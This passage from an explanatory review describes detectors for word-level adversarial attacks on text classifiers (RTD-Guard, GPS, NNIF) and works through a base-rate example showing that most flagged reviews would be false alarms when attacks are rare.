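*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements. It uses an existing language model, trained to spot replaced words, to identify the most suspicious words in a text. It then masks those words and queries the victim classifier before and after masking. The detector's score is the square of the change in the predicted label's probability. If masking "winsome" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.55 to 0.25, the score is 0.09. A change from 0.80 to 0.78 in an ordinary review scores 0.0004. Zhu, Li and colleagues report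 better results than earlier detectors against four word-level attacks.

Zhu and colleagues object to detectors that rank words by importance because an attacker chooses words that matter for the correct label, while a detector can only rank words for the label the attack produced. The GPS results suggest this is not always a serious problem. On business reviews with one to six altered words, the gradient ranking put over 80% of those words in its top 20. NNIF also uses the altered label, but treats weak support for that label among the neighbours as a sign of an attack.

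Half of the texts used to test NNIF and GPS were adversarial, but a real service would probably receive a much smaller share. Suppose one review in 100 is adversarial and a detector is right 90% of the time on both ordinary and adversarial reviews. Out of 10,000 reviews, it would flag 90 of the 100 adversarial ones and 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only one in twelve flagged reviews would be adversarial.
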